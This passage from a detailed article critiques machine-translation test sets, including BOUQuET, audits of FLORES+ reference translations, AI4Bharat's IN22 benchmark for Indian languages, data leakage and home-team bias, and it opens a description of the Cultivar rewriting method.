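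To make the set parallel, the linguists translated their own sentences into English, then translated the other 1,750 from English into their own languages. English often omits details that other languages require. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026), which adapts the 1,012 devtest sentences of FLORES+, identified gendered references in 363 of the Spanish versions but only 155 of the English ones. To supply missing details such as the speaker's gender and the level of formality, Andrews and colleagues attached notes to the sentences. They also checked each paragraph for coherence, and found a Russian version that used three different names for the same Indonesian potato fritters.

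Seven-eighths of BOUQuET's Hindi is translated from English, and much of that English was itself translated from another language. A researcher can select the original Hindi sentences, but the public test portion should have only about 107 of them among its 854 sentences. That is enough to show what kinds of mistakes a system makes, but too few to rank systems that perform similarly. The instructions also imply that one linguist wrote all 250 sentences for a language. If so, the Hindi comments reflect one person's idea of how Hindi speakers comment.

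#### Coverage

BOUQuET had 55 languages in its 2025 paper. Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) report in *Omnilingual MT* that it had 275 language varieties from 56 families by March 2026. They class 101 of these as having very few resources or none, compared with 34 of the 213 varieties they count in FLORES+. Volunteers and the Mozilla Foundation produced 18 of the translations, and Meta paid for the rest.

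Translators can work from English or any of the eight original languages, and Meta also used Swahili as a bridge language. Alastruey and colleagues found that French, Indonesian, Swahili and Spanish made it easier to find translators and to translate. Companies that worked only from English charged more, delivered worse translations and left a significant part of the work unfinished. Hindi was among the less helpful bridge languages, which is disappointing for anyone who hoped it would make translating into India's smaller languages easier.

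The language list on Meta's *BOUQuET* dataset card includes 19 of India's 22 scheduled languages. One of the 19 is Punjabi in Gurmukhi, the script used in India, although the list labels it "Western Punjabi". BOUQuET lacks Kashmiri, Manipuri and Sanskrit, but it has the three scheduled languages that FLORES-200 omits, as well as Bhili. It also has Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Urdu in Latin letters, so researchers can test the spelling that many Indians use on their phones. It may still contain less Hinglish than real messages do, because under the guidelines on Meta's *BOUQuET* page, volunteers may mix languages where that is normal but should prefer the unmixed version when both sound equally natural.

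#### Results

Andrews and colleagues measured how well each test set represents different kinds of text. They converted 2,000 sentences from each set into numerical representations of meaning, did the same for public collections of text such as fiction, Reddit posts and dialogue, and calculated the distance between them. BOUQuET was consistently the closest to the public collections. However, the team had studied the same collections beforehand to guide its writers, which weakens this evidence. Similarity to Reddit posts is also weak evidence of similarity to what people write in a Lucknow neighbourhood group.

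They then ran 14 translation systems with downloadable weights on BOUQuET, FLORES+ and NTREX, in every direction between the eight original languages and English. They scored the translations from 0 to 1 with CometKiwi, a variant of COMET that needs no reference translation. Eleven of the 14 systems scored higher on BOUQuET than on FLORES+. The best system, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 0.70 on BOUQuET, 0.68 on FLORES+ and 0.67 on NTREX. BOUQuET's sentences are shorter, averaging 14 to 19 words in English depending on the domain, compared with 23 to 24 in FLORES.

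The advantage may not extend to smaller languages. Alastruey and colleagues report chrF++ scores for translation from English into five African languages. A *No Language Left Behind* model scored higher on BOUQuET (31.8) than on FLORES+ (29.0), but Llama 3.1 8B scored lower on BOUQuET (8.5) than on FLORES+ (10.1).

The new content hardly changed how the 14 systems compared. Their BOUQuET scores had a correlation of 0.95 with their scores on both FLORES+ and NTREX, while the scores on those two older sets had a correlation of 0.99 with each other. Using FLORES to choose among these systems for major languages would have led to much the same choice. This is evidence against the strongest complaints about FLORES's content, but it isn't conclusive, because most of the input in the test is still translated from English.

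Andrews and colleagues also tested whole paragraphs and report a correlation of 0.92 between BOUQuET and NTREX, but the average scores printed in the same table give a correlation of about 0.06. One system, MADLAD-3B, ranks last of the 14 on BOUQuET paragraphs but second on NTREX documents. The NTREX documents average 389 words, seven times the length of a BOUQuET paragraph, so the metric may have failed on them. These figures are not evidence either way until someone recalculates them.

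The averages also hide differences that matter to users. The three best systems did worst on comments, conversations, how-to texts and fiction, domains that neither FLORES nor NTREX includes. Aya Expanse 8B came second overall on BOUQuET but tied for sixth when translating into Hindi.

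## Faulty reference translations and points earned by copying

A well-chosen test sentence still gives a misleading result if its reference translation is wrong. *Improved Norwegian Bokmål Translations for FLORES* (Mæhlum, Evensen and Scherrer, 2025) gives an example from a FLORES sentence about a former mayor of São Paulo who drafted a bill, meaning a proposed law. The Norwegian version that went into FLORES+ in November 2024 translates "bill" as *regning*, which means a bill to be paid. A system that makes the same mistake matches the reference better here than one that correctly writes *lovforslag* ("proposed law"). The correct translation loses the match for that word, for the article before it, which has a different gender, and for every longer sequence containing either.

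If such errors are random, they lower every system's score by a similar amount, and the ranking may stay the same. They do more harm when the reference shares mistakes with one of the systems, for example because a translator pasted in that system's output.

The risk of faulty translations is greatest in languages that few people can translate or check. *No Language Left Behind* notes that the translation industry rarely handles low-resource languages. Sicilian and Buginese, a language of Indonesia, were among the languages that took 287 days to complete, and ten languages in FLORES-200 needed re-translation. A company that can find only a handful of Buginese translators has little choice of whom to hire, and its reviewer may be no more experienced than its translator.

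### An audit of four languages

In August 2025, Taguchi and colleagues published an audit of FLORES+ in Asante Twi (from Ghana), Japanese, Jinghpaw and South Azerbaijani (mainly from Iran). For each language, one native speaker compared the first 50 sentences of the development set with the English originals. The annotators labelled the errors using the FLORES-101 categories and graded each faulty sentence as minor, major or critical. A critical error makes the text unusable because the reader can't get the essential meaning.

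Taguchi and colleagues gave three points for a correct sentence, two for a minor error, one for a major error and none for a critical error, then divided by the maximum possible. The Jinghpaw speaker found one correct sentence and 13 with critical errors. Given the published score, the other 36 must consist of 21 with minor errors and 15 with major ones:

(3 × 1 + 2 × 21 + 1 × 15 + 0 × 13) / (3 × 50) = 60 / 150 = 40%.

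| Language | Correct sentences (of 50) | Critical errors | Score by sentence | Score by word count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asante Twi | 27 | 0 | 70 | 94 |
| Japanese | 34 | 4 | 76 | 83 |
| Jinghpaw | 1 | 13 | 40 | 71 |
| South Azerbaijani | 12 | 1 | 64 | 86 |

All four sentence scores are far below the 90 that FLORES requires, but the scores aren't directly comparable. Goyal and colleagues chose 90 after pilot experiments, and their unpublished formula may be more lenient. Under the audit's formula, a language can reach 90 only if at least 35 of the 50 sentences are flawless, and it needs more than 35 if any of the others has a major or critical error. Asante Twi passes under a second formula, shown in the last column, which counts a minor error as 1, a major one as 5 and a critical one as 10, then divides the total by the number of words.

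The critical errors are better evidence because they don't depend on either formula. In one English sentence, police asked protesters to move back onto the pavement because they had to balance the right to protest against the growing traffic. In the Jinghpaw reference, translated back into English, "they" told people to move sideways and to organise the houses that blocked the way. The reference doesn't mention police, protesters or the right to protest, so a system that includes all three gets no credit for them. Japanese had four critical errors despite having plenty of professional translators, so a shortage of translators can't be the whole explanation.

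The South Azerbaijani problems are mostly spelling errors, which appear in 29 of the 38 faulty sentences. A recurring one was a missing zero-width non-joiner, an invisible character that keeps two letters from connecting. Spelling varies in modern South Azerbaijani, so another annotator might have accepted many of these sentences. But spelling strongly affects word matching. The annotator's corrections changed about 16% of the characters but required edits equal to 64% of the word count. A system that spelled words the annotator's way would therefore lose many BLEU matches and fewer chrF++ matches.

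Some English sentences have no good reference in the target language. The Jinghpaw annotator knew no widely accepted terms for "pit stop", "net point", the season "spring" or a "goal" in football. Neither the Jinghpaw nor the Asante Twi annotator knew how to translate a sporting "season", and the Japanese annotator didn't know the motor-racing term "co-driver". In these cases a translator has to borrow, paraphrase or invent a term, and a system gets full marks only if it happens to make the same choice as the translator.

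All these percentages are imprecise. If the 50 sentences were a random sample, 13 critical errors would be consistent with a true rate of about 16% to 40%. But the sentences are the first 50 in the file, and FLORES takes three or four from each article, so they probably represent about 14 articles. With one annotator per language, nobody can separate errors from personal taste. Taguchi and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and the lack of second opinions, and say they stopped at 50 because the technical sentences took a long time to assess. Their Japanese tally also looks odd, with 25 cases of untranslated text in only 16 faulty sentences. Perhaps the annotator counted some sentences more than once.

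### Copying names

Taguchi and colleagues also tested whether a system could earn points on FLORES+ by copying named entities. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o extract the names from each English sentence and used those names as the "translation", adding the word "dummy" fifty times because BLEU penalises short output. In languages that use the Latin alphabet, these fake translations had an average BLEU of 0.29, which the paper describes as non-trivial.

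The score is 0.29 out of 100, since the paper's appendix multiplies the shares by 100. The padding also rules out a scale from 0 to 1, on which the result would be startling. With fifty useless words in every output, a sentence would need more than twenty matching words from its names for its share of single-word matches to reach 29%, and the English sentences average only 21 words in total.

Copying names adds little to a BLEU score. Suppose a 53-word output matches the reference only in three separate one-word names. Then 3/53, or 5.7%, of its single words match. The scoring software replaces the zeros for longer sequences with small positive values, which gives a BLEU of about 0.9. Without that smoothing, the score would be zero. The 1.3-billion-parameter model from *No Language Left Behind* scored 10.97 translating from English into Jinghpaw, nearly forty times the average for copied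 names.

Copying names alone is therefore not a way to cheat on FLORES+. But the experiment is weak evidence of how much names contribute to the scores of real systems, because the padding dilutes them. In an ordinary 20-word translation, three correct names would be 3 of 20 words instead of 3 of 53, and about two-thirds of the development sentences contain a name. Rescoring real translations with the names removed would measure their contribution directly. Systems also deserve some credit for names, since a news report with the wrong names is a bad translation. The objection that systems earn points by copying names is weaker still for Hindi or Tamil, because a system normally has to write names in another script, and copied English letters would match almost nothing.

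### Training on Jinghpaw stories

A training experiment in the same paper gives better evidence that FLORES+ can mislead developers. Taguchi and colleagues took the 1.3-billion-parameter model and a 600-million-parameter one and trained them further on Jinghpaw text with English translations. The main training set had 38,113 sentence pairs from recorded folktales and oral histories in PARADISEC, an archive of endangered languages and cultures, and another had 3,151 example sentences from a dictionary. They tested the models on 743 other sentences from the recordings, on FLORES+ and on 222 sentences of dialogue from a Jinghpaw reader. A typical sentence from the recordings is about how hard it was for two people to cross a river.

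The BLEU scores of the larger model for translation from Jinghpaw into English were:

| Further training | Narratives | FLORES+ | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.29 | 13.95 | 16.66 |
| Narratives | 12.95 | 5.48 | 18.09 |
| Dictionary | 4.23 | 10.90 | 24.57 |
| Narratives and dictionary | 12.95 | 5.41 | 23.49 |

Training on narratives reversed the order of the first two tests. A developer who relied on FLORES+ would have rejected the model that was much better at translating stories.

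The training and test narratives come from the same collection, so the model may have learned the collection's recurring characters, storytelling formulas and the linguist's way of translating them, rather than Jinghpaw in general. The gain of more than ten points on narratives is therefore weak evidence by itself.

The dialogues are a fairer test because they are a different kind of text from the training narratives. On the dialogues, narrative training improved the larger model's translation into English by only 1.4 points and the smaller model's by 5.1. From English into Jinghpaw, the gains were 7.5 and 5.9 points. FLORES+ scores fell in all four comparisons, so the disagreement between the tests isn't confined to stories. Still, Keita Kurabe, one of the paper's authors, compiled the narratives, the dictionary and the dialogues. These texts may share spelling habits and a style of English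 translation, which could explain some of the gain.

The paper also says that the original models did much worse on both narratives and dialogue than on FLORES+, but its table clearly supports this only for narratives. The larger model's BLEU was higher on dialogue than on FLORES+ (16.66 against 13.95), although chrF++ was lower (33.4 against 37.3).

The lower FLORES+ scores probably have two causes. Training on folktales can make a model forget how to translate news, a real loss for anyone who wants to read it. The Jinghpaw sentences in FLORES+, which the model is translating from here, are also poor. A model can't recover the word "police" from a sentence that only says "they", even if it has learned better Jinghpaw. The experiment can't separate these causes, but in either case a developer who wants a model to translate conversations should test it on them.

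### Corrections in African languages

Native speakers had already found similar faults in African-language translations. For *Towards Afrocentric NLP for African Languages* (2022), a linguist checked a random 57% of the Yorùbá data in FLORES-101. Yorùbá is a language of Nigeria and Benin. The linguist found misspellings, inconsistent spellings, badly adapted loanwords and wrong tone marks, but didn't assess grammar or meaning.

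For *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues, 2024), volunteers who spoke Hausa, Northern Sotho, Tsonga or Zulu reviewed the public FLORES sentences and rewrote the faulty ones. They changed 6% to 8% of the sentences in Northern Sotho and Tsonga, and about a fifth in Zulu. In Hausa they changed 63% of the development set but only 7% of devtest.

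The reviewers probably applied a stricter standard to the Hausa development set than to the devtest set, since the translators are unlikely to have done so much better on one half of the same job. The devtest corrections were also heavier, with 49% of the distinct words differing between the old and new versions, compared with 25% in the development set. That would fit a reviewer who fixed only the worst devtest sentences. The share of corrected sentences therefore reflects the reviewer's standard as much as the quality of the translation.

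Many of the individual errors are still obvious. The Hausa reference translates Planned Parenthood, an American health organisation, as if the words meant "planned parents". The Zulu reference turns the London street Whitehall into "at the white wall". In both cases a system that correctly kept the name would lose points, whereas the copying experiment looked for points gained by copying. A Northern Sotho sentence about a Caesarean birth implies that the baby, Nadia, was also the patient.

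Other changes are closer to policy choices. The reviewers replaced borrowed words with native ones and chose one Zulu name for January where the old text had three. These changes make the references more consistent, but a system that used a borrowed word wasn't necessarily wrong.

The Hausa reviewers suspected that someone had used machine translation. They ran the English through Google Translate and found few identical sentences but several of the same wrong word choices. This suggests machine translation but doesn't prove it, since Google's system may have changed and other engines also translate Hausa. Abdulmumin and colleagues compared only the old and new references and didn't rescore any systems, so their study doesn't show how much the errors affected systems' scores.

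Some reported faults affect whole languages. *GlotLID* (2023), a study of language-identification software, reports a complaint that the Cantonese data was "completely wrong". According to Abdulmumin and colleagues, the Cantonese translations were Mandarin written in traditional characters. They also report complaints that the text for four Arabic dialects was too close to Standard Arabic.

### How much corrections change the scores

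The clearest measurement of faulty translations is for Norwegian. In January 2024, Mæhlum and colleagues reported problems to the FLORES-101 team with the text in Bokmål, the more common of Norway's two written standards. It used the word for a clothes iron where the English meant the metal. By November, FLORES+ had a new version in which every sentence was different, but it also had errors, including the waiter's bill. Mæhlum and colleagues then corrected that version, changing 64% of the sentences in the devtest set and 71% in the development set.

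They had three systems translate the English development set into Bokmål and scored the same output against each version of the references:

| BLEU for the same output | Original references | 2024 revision | 2025 correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB | 31.3 | 59.0 | 52.0 |
| MADLAD | 33.4 | 62.1 | 56.1 |
| OPUS-MT | 34.9 | 69.5 | 60.1 |

NLLB here is a 1.3-billion-parameter model from *No Language Left Behind*. Its score varies by almost 28 points although its output did not change. Anyone who compared an old published score with one on the new references could mistake the difference for better translation. The order of the systems stayed the same, but the gap between the best and worst grew from 3.6 points to 10.5 in the 2024 revision, then shrank to 8.1.

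Better references can lower scores. Correcting the 2024 revision lowered all three scores by six to nine points. Mæhlum and colleagues suspect that the uncorrected version contained more translationese, which the systems also produce. For instance, all three systems copied the English word for chemical elements as *elementer*, while the corrected reference uses the proper Norwegian term, *grunnstoffer*.

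Errors explain only part of the 21-point difference between the original and the 2025 correction. The original followed English sentence structure less closely, so even its good sentences would match machine output less often. The correction started from the 2024 revision and left its awkward but acceptable wording unchanged, which probably keeps scores somewhat high.

Corrections to the FLORES+ sentences in Tamazight, a Berber language of Morocco, hardly changed translation scores. Öktem, Farhi and colleagues (2025) report in *Correcting the Tamazight Portions of FLORES+ and OLDI Seed Datasets* that linguists changed 36% of the sentences, but existing models' average chrF++ score rose by 0.14 points from English into Tamazight and 0.23 in the other direction.

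Most of the Tamazight edits were small. A rough calculation from the published overlap figures suggests that the linguists replaced about one word in nine in a third of the devtest sentences, or about 4% of the whole text. The systems were weak, with BLEU scores of 5 to 8 into Tamazight before further training, so most of their output matched neither the original nor the revised references. The Norwegian systems were much stronger and the revisions much larger. Reference errors probably matter more as systems improve, because more of a good system's correct words can be counted as wrong, but these two cases differ in too many ways to prove it.

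The FLORES+ maintainers have adopted both corrections. The Open Language Data Initiative's *Dataset card for Norwegian Bokmål (moderate variety)* and *Dataset card for Standard Moroccan Tamazight* credit the 2025 work. The name Standard Moroccan Tamazight also corrects FLORES-200, which had labelled the text as Central Atlas Tamazight, a different variety. In its 2026 call, WMT still invites substantial improvements. Repairs don't automatically reach tests built on earlier releases. Belebele took its Norwegian passages from FLORES-200, and its reading questions inherited the faults.

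### Indian languages

Nobody appears to have published a comparable audit of the FLORES references in an Indian language. For 2025, Dale and colleagues list revisions of existing FLORES+ text only for Norwegian and Tamazight; the Indian entries are new translations. The Hindi references may well be good because many professionals translate between English and Hindi, but the Japanese and Norwegian references show that having many translators doesn't guarantee quality. The Santali and Kashmiri references are more worrying because those languages have fewer translators.

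Checking the reference translations would take fairly little work. The two Norwegian annotators spent about 25 hours each on 2,009 sentences, or a combined minute and a half per sentence. At that pace, the 22 scheduled languages would take about 1,100 hours, though languages without settled spelling would need longer. If two people independently marked the same random sample before either corrected anything, the results would also show how often they agree on what counts as an error.

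## IN22, a translation test built on Indian subject matter

Even with corrected references, FLORES still contains sentences about São Paulo and Whitehall. In 2023, a team led by AI4Bharat, a research lab at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, built IN22 from new sentences (Gala et al., 2023). They did so because no test covered all 22 scheduled languages, and because FLORES and the WMT tests contained few Indian names, places or customs. In the talk *Advances in Multilingual Machine Translation and Evaluation for Indian Languages*, Dabre (2024), one of the builders, added that existing tests varied too little in subject, sentence length and source, and included no conversation.

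WMT covered only four Indian languages in its first 16 years. In 2024 it ran a translation competition covering English and all 22 scheduled Indian languages. Dabre and Kunchukuttan (2024), two of IN22's builders, describe the competition in *Findings of WMT 2024's MultiIndic22MT Shared Task*.

### Where the sentences come from

IN22 has 2,527 English sentences with translations into all 22 languages, which gives 506 translation directions. The first 512 sentences come from Wikipedia. The team dropped sentences with fewer than six words or more than 80, and any that shared four consecutive words with a FLORES sentence. This last rule is strict, since sharing a phrase as common as "one of the most" excludes a sentence, but Wikipedia has plenty of others to choose from. Another 512 come from Indian government websites and digital libraries, where the team looked for PDFs, hoping that their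 text had not already entered the web crawls that developers use for training.

These 1,024 written sentences form IN22-Gen and cover 13 domains: culture, economy, education, entertainment, geography, government, health, industry, law, news, religion, sport and tourism. According to the dataset page, *IN22-Gen*, each domain has 80 sentences, half from each source, except news, which has 64. Besides law and religion, FLORES lacks labels for culture, economy and industry.

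Each written sentence comes with a block of three context sentences, usually including the one before and the one after. Translators could use the block to work out, for example, whether "the judge" is a man or a woman, which can affect Hindi verb endings. The context isn't translated, so IN22-Gen can't test the translation of whole passages.

The remaining 1,503 sentences make up IN22-Conv, a set of 44 conversations. Two staff members received a prompt and a scenario and played the two speakers in English. One prompt was about a joint affidavit for registering a marriage, and another was about student discounts at the Qutub Minar, a medieval tower in Delhi. The sentences average 10 words, compared with 23 to 26 in the written sets. Translators saw the whole conversation.

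*IN22-Conv* divides these sentences among 16 domains. Five deal with services and official matters: government (116 sentences), law (96), insurance (82), healthcare (67) and banking (57). The other eleven, with 73 to 120 sentences each, are hobbies, daily dialogue, school life, college life, sport, entertainment, arts, culture, history, geography and tourism. At about 34 sentences per conversation, the banking sentences make up fewer than two conversations, so a separate banking score would mean very little.

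### What makes a test India-centric

Gala and colleagues call IN22 India-centric, a term that could refer to a test's languages, subjects, sources, writers or users.

| | Wikipedia sentences | Government and library sentences | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | All 22 scheduled | All 22 scheduled | All 22 scheduled |
| Subjects | Mixed | Chosen with a focus on India | Everyday life in India |
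| Sources | English Wikipedia | Indian institutions | Written for the test |
| Writers | Wikipedia editors anywhere | Probably mostly Indian | Project staff |
| Users | Not consulted | Not consulted | Not consulted |

IN22 is most clearly Indian in its choice of languages, although it leaves out every unscheduled one. Its subject matter is less clearly Indian. Gala and colleagues say in their introduction that the written sentences come from India-specific articles, but when they describe how they chose the sentences, they mention an Indian focus only for the half taken from government and library sources. The first item on the dataset page belongs to that half and is labelled "culture". It describes the shoes, ties and perfume of service workers, and could come from a hospitality textbook in any country.

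The first conversation is much more Indian. A mother explains to her child that 14 April is a holiday because it is the birthday of B. R. Ambedkar, who helped draft India's constitution. But she also praises "the vibrant democratic structure that India prides itself upon", which sounds more like a school essay than a mother talking. Staff acting out a scene in English may not say what a family in Nagpur would say in Marathi.

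The references are also more formal than much everyday writing. The guidelines required each language's official script, and reviewers removed dialect features they considered inappropriate. For Assamese and Odia, the guidelines favoured "original" forms over those influenced by larger neighbours such as Bengali. A system could therefore score lower for writing the way people in a border district talk.

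None of the sentences came from asking Indians what they need translated. The government text probably comes closest to reflecting those needs, because state agencies have to publish such material in several languages.

### The check for machine-translated references

Translators had to work from scratch, and reviewers with at least five years' experience accepted, corrected or rejected each sentence. The team also looked for signs of copied machine translation:

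1. A translator completed a batch of sentences on a platform that showed no machine output.
2. The team translated the same English sentences with every system that supported the language, out of Google Translate, Microsoft Azure, a *No Language Left Behind* model and IndicTrans1, the predecessor of IndicTrans2.
3. It calculated the BLEU score of each system's output against the translator's version.
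4. If any two of those scores differed by more than 10 points, a new translator redid the batch and the team repeated the check.

An independent translation should resemble the output of all the systems about equally. Suppose a Marathi batch scores 31 against Google, 29 against Azure, 27 against the *No Language Left Behind* model and 25 against IndicTrans1. The largest gap is 6, so the batch passes. If it instead scores 55 against Google and about 30 against the others, the translator probably started from Google's output.

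The rule uses only the differences between scores, so it can miss copying when the systems produce similar translations. A copied batch might score 55 against Google and 46 or more against the rest, and it would pass. A translator could also avoid detection by copying only a few sentences in a large batch, editing the output heavily or using a system that isn't on the list. The rule can also flag honest work, because an honest translation will score much higher against a good system than against a bad one.

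The comparison also needs at least two systems. Six languages had fewer, judging by what the systems supported in May 2023. None supported Bodo or Sindhi in Devanagari, only Google supported Dogri and Manipuri in Meitei script, and only *No Language Left Behind* supported Kashmiri and Santali. Bodo translators had no Bodo engine to copy from, but the languages with one system are more worrying because a translator could copy from it and there would be no second score to help detect the copying.

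Some translators for Dogri, Konkani, Maithili and Santali were not proficient in English, so they worked from a translation into a language they knew better: Hindi for Dogri and Maithili, Marathi for Konkani, and Bengali for Santali. Gala and colleagues describe this as part of their general workflow, so it probably applies to the test as well as the training data. Any mistake in the Hindi version could reappear in the Dogri one.

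### Results in 2023

IN22 made it possible to measure progress in languages that had hardly any tests. The biggest gains were in Dogri, Manipuri and Santali, where IndicTrans2 had only one competitor each: Google for the first two and *No Language Left Behind* for Santali. The chrF++ scores for translation from English were:

| Language | Written: IndicTrans2 | Written: competitor | Conversations: IndicTrans2 | Conversations: competitor |
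|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogri | 57.8 | 47.8 | 53.9 | 40.1 |
| Manipuri (Meitei script) | 44.6 | 35.0 | 40.2 | 31.2 |
| Santali | 33.4 | 25.5 | 34.6 | 18.0 |

Gala and colleagues credit human-translated training data. They commissioned roughly 24,000 to 27,000 sentence pairs in each of these languages, far fewer than the millions they mined for Hindi. In Santali, a final round of training on human translations raised the written score from 26.5 to 33.4.

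Conversations were harder to translate overall. Averaged over the 22 languages, IndicTrans2 scored 48.6 on written text and 44.8 on conversations when translating from English. In Kannada, its score fell from 51.0 to 33.8, and Google and Azure also scored between 33 and 34 on conversations. Since three separately built systems dropped to the same level, the most likely cause is the reference translations, which may use spoken forms that none of the systems produce. In that case, the low scores would be a poor measure of whether a Kannada speaker would understand the output.

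Scores also can't be compared between languages. IndicTrans2's highest score when translating from English was 68.2, for Urdu, but Gala and colleagues found that the software they used to split Urdu into words had inflated the score. They asked people to rate translations of 100 of the written sentences. Across languages, the ratings correlated only weakly with chrF++ scores (0.12, or 0.25 without Urdu).

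The ratings support IndicTrans2's lead, though the margin is modest. In the 12 rated languages that all the systems covered, its adjusted ratings average 4.22 out of 5, compared with 4.07 for Azure, 4.02 for *No Language Left Behind* and 3.90 for Google. Azure was slightly ahead in Tamil.

### Language models in 2026

By October 2026, researchers were using IN22 to test general-purpose language models. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), from NVIDIA and AI4Bharat, compares ten models that anyone can download. The table shows how six of them scored on translation from English, with chrF++ scores for IN22 and a judge's scores for a newer test, Indic Translation Bench.

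| Model | IN22 written | IN22 conversations | Indic Translation Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 49.7 | 47.4 | 58.7 |
| Sarvam 105B | 47.1 | 45.9 | 81.5 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 46.8 | 42.1 | 59.8 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super 120B | 43.0 | 40.4 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 36.9 | 34.0 | 10.8 |
| Sarvam 30B | 17.2 | 6.5 | 2.8 |

In 2023, IndicTrans2 averaged 48.6 across all 22 languages and 52.4 across the 12 with the most data. Whether Gemma's 49.7 is better depends on which languages its average covers.

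A direct comparison in the same paper suggests that Gemma still trails IndicTrans2, a specialised model from 2023. On IndicGenBench's FLORES sentences, IndicTrans2 scored 53.8 in those 12 languages and Gemma 49.6. In six lower-resource languages the scores were 38.7 and 29.9, and in Bodo 44.0 and 19.5.

Sarvam 30B's score of 6.5 on conversations probably doesn't reflect its translation ability. The same model scored 95.5% on a maths test in Indian languages, so it can evidently read them. It may have returned something other than a plain translation.

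Sarvam 105B was slightly behind Gemma on IN22 but far ahead on Indic Translation Bench. The tests use different sentences and scoring methods, and either could explain the reversal. A judge may give credit for natural wording that doesn't match a reference, or it may give higher scores to one model's style.

### English originals

IN22's original sentences are all in English, so a Hindi-to-English test on it uses translationese as input, as Gala and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the Hindi version of the sentence about service workers calls them *seva sambandhi log*, literally "service-related people", a phrase that someone writing originally in Hindi would be unlikely to choose.

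English originals may also distort tests between two Indian languages. IndicTrans2 can translate Hindi to Marathi directly or through English. On IN22, the direct model ran twice as fast but usually scored about a point lower. However, the Hindi and Marathi sentences are both translations of the same English sentence, so translating through English loses little.

Translating through English could lose more when the original is in Hindi. Hindi *mausi* means a mother's sister, and Marathi has an equivalent, *mavshi*. If the first step turns *mausi* into "aunt", the second may wrongly produce *atya*, a father's sister. A test that starts from the English word "aunt" never penalises this mistake.

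Singh, Mishra and colleagues (2026) address the problem in *COILD*, a training corpus with a test set of 2,000 sentences first written in Hindi. Its sources include government publications, newspapers, textbooks and other books. Education has 600 of the test sentences, while agriculture, climate, governance, healthcare, the judiciary, science and technology, and tourism have 200 each. Neither IN22 nor FLORES has an agriculture domain. For each language, one expert translated the sentences and another checked them.

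COILD covers 21 of the scheduled languages, all but Sanskrit. It also pairs Tamil with Kannada, Malayalam and Telugu, but Singh and colleagues say that each numbered sentence is the same in every language and that the 2,000 originals are Hindi, so the Tamil side appears to be translated too. The set consists of single sentences rather than passages or conversations. It is a better test than IN22 for translating a Hindi farming notice into Odia, but it can't replace IN22 for Hindi to English because it has no English side. Gala and colleagues announced in 2023 that they were preparing tests with originals in all 22 languages.

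### A test and a competitor from the same team

The team that built IN22 also trained IndicTrans2, whose training translations came from the same platform, guidelines and pool of translators as the test set's. IndicTrans2 could therefore learn the team's habits, such as which of two Dogri words to use for "office", and score higher on IN22 as a result.

The Dogri results fit this suspicion. When translating from English, Google scored 7 points lower in Dogri than in Hindi, while IndicTrans2 scored a point higher in Dogri. The project credits only six Dogri translators, so some of them probably worked on both the training data and the test. But Google's system may also just have been weak in Dogri.

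There is slightly better evidence from the training stages. A round of training on human translations, most of them the team's own, raised the average score from English by 2.2 points on IN22's written text and 2.7 on its conversations. On FLORES, which other translators produced, the gain was 1.5. The difference suggests a home advantage of about a point, although the two tests also differ in their languages and subjects. An advantage of that size would not explain the 10-point lead in Dogri, but it could explain much of the 1.7-point average lead over Azure. (Microsoft helped to pay for the benchmark, with no visible benefit to its own system.)

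Later systems can share this advantage. Krutrim, an Indian AI company, built its translation model on IndicTrans2, trained it on the same corpus and reported strong IN22 scores. Sarvam developed its 22-language model, Sarvam-Translate, with AI4Bharat. COILD has the same problem, because Singh and colleagues tested models they had just trained on COILD's own translations. A fair comparison would need reference translations from people who had no part in any system's training data.

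### Leaks into training data

IN22 has been public since 2023, so later models may have been trained on its answers. The original download of the conversations, *IN22-Conv*, requires a login, but this gives little protection because a second copy is online as a single data file. Anyone collecting training data online could pick it up without noticing.

Half of the written sentences were in training data from the start, because they come from Wikipedia, which most language models are trained on, and the dataset gives the address of each article. A model translating one of these sentences from Hindi into English may reproduce the original from memory instead of translating. Taking other sentences from government PDFs was a sensible precaution in 2023, but developers now extract training text from PDFs as well.

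If a model translates the Wikipedia half into English unusually well but not the government half, memorization is a likely reason. IndicTrans2's scores, which predate the newest models, could show how much of the gap comes from one half being easier.

### Other Indian translation tests

Other teams have built tests for particular uses. *BhashaSutra* (2026), a survey of Indian language data, lists translation resources for governance, law, education, online shopping and poetry. *CorIL* (2025), a corpus of translations between Indian languages, reports separate test scores for general, health and government text alongside scores on FLORES and IN22. A health agency could find CorIL's health scores more useful than results on IN22's 80 health sentences.

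*BaatCheet* (2026) covers dialogue, including direct translation from Hindi into Tamil and Telugu. On its human-translated training portion, Sarvam-Translate had a COMET score of 0.81 from English into Telugu but only 0.67 from Hindi into Telugu. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 and 0.87, respectively. Someone choosing between the models on the English results would have seen a difference of 0.02 and missed the 0.20 difference in translation from Hindi.

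Whole documents remain hard to test. *Indic Translate*, a model for English and the 22 languages, accepts up to 32,768 tokens at once. IN22's longest connected texts are its conversations, at a few hundred words each, and researchers mostly score them one sentence at a time. A model that changes the Hindi word for a government scheme halfway through a document would lose few points on such a test.

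*AdiBhashaa* (2025) tests translation between Hindi or English and four tribal languages (Bhili, Mundari, Gondi and Santali), of which only Santali is scheduled. Native speakers rated some of the output, which matters because COMET's underlying model supports none of the four. The English side is weaker because the team translated the Hindi sentences with IndicTrans2 and inspected a sample. A Bhili-to-English score therefore partly measures how closely a system's output matches that of IndicTrans2.

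## Translating the same sentence about different countries

Comparing scores on two unrelated test sets, such as IN22 and FLORES, can't isolate the effect of content. A model that scores lower on IN22 may be weak on Indian content, but IN22's conversations also have much shorter sentences, and different translators wrote its references. Changing the references alone can shift a score by more than 20 points, as the Norwegian corrections showed.

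In a controlled comparison, researchers keep a sentence's structure but replace its places, people and customs with ones from another country, then measure how much the translation score changes. Chen and colleagues did this in August 2026 with Cultivar, a set of rewritten FLORES sentences.

### How the rewriting works

1. Software marked the named entities in the English sentences of the FLORES development set, and the team corrected its mistakes.
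2. The team picked 200 sentences that had at least two names. It skipped sentences dominated by numbers and topics such as medicine, where the names are the same everywhere.
3. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 received each sentence in the source language, its English version and the name of a country. It rewrote both versions to fit the country, keeping the grammar, tone and length as close as it could.
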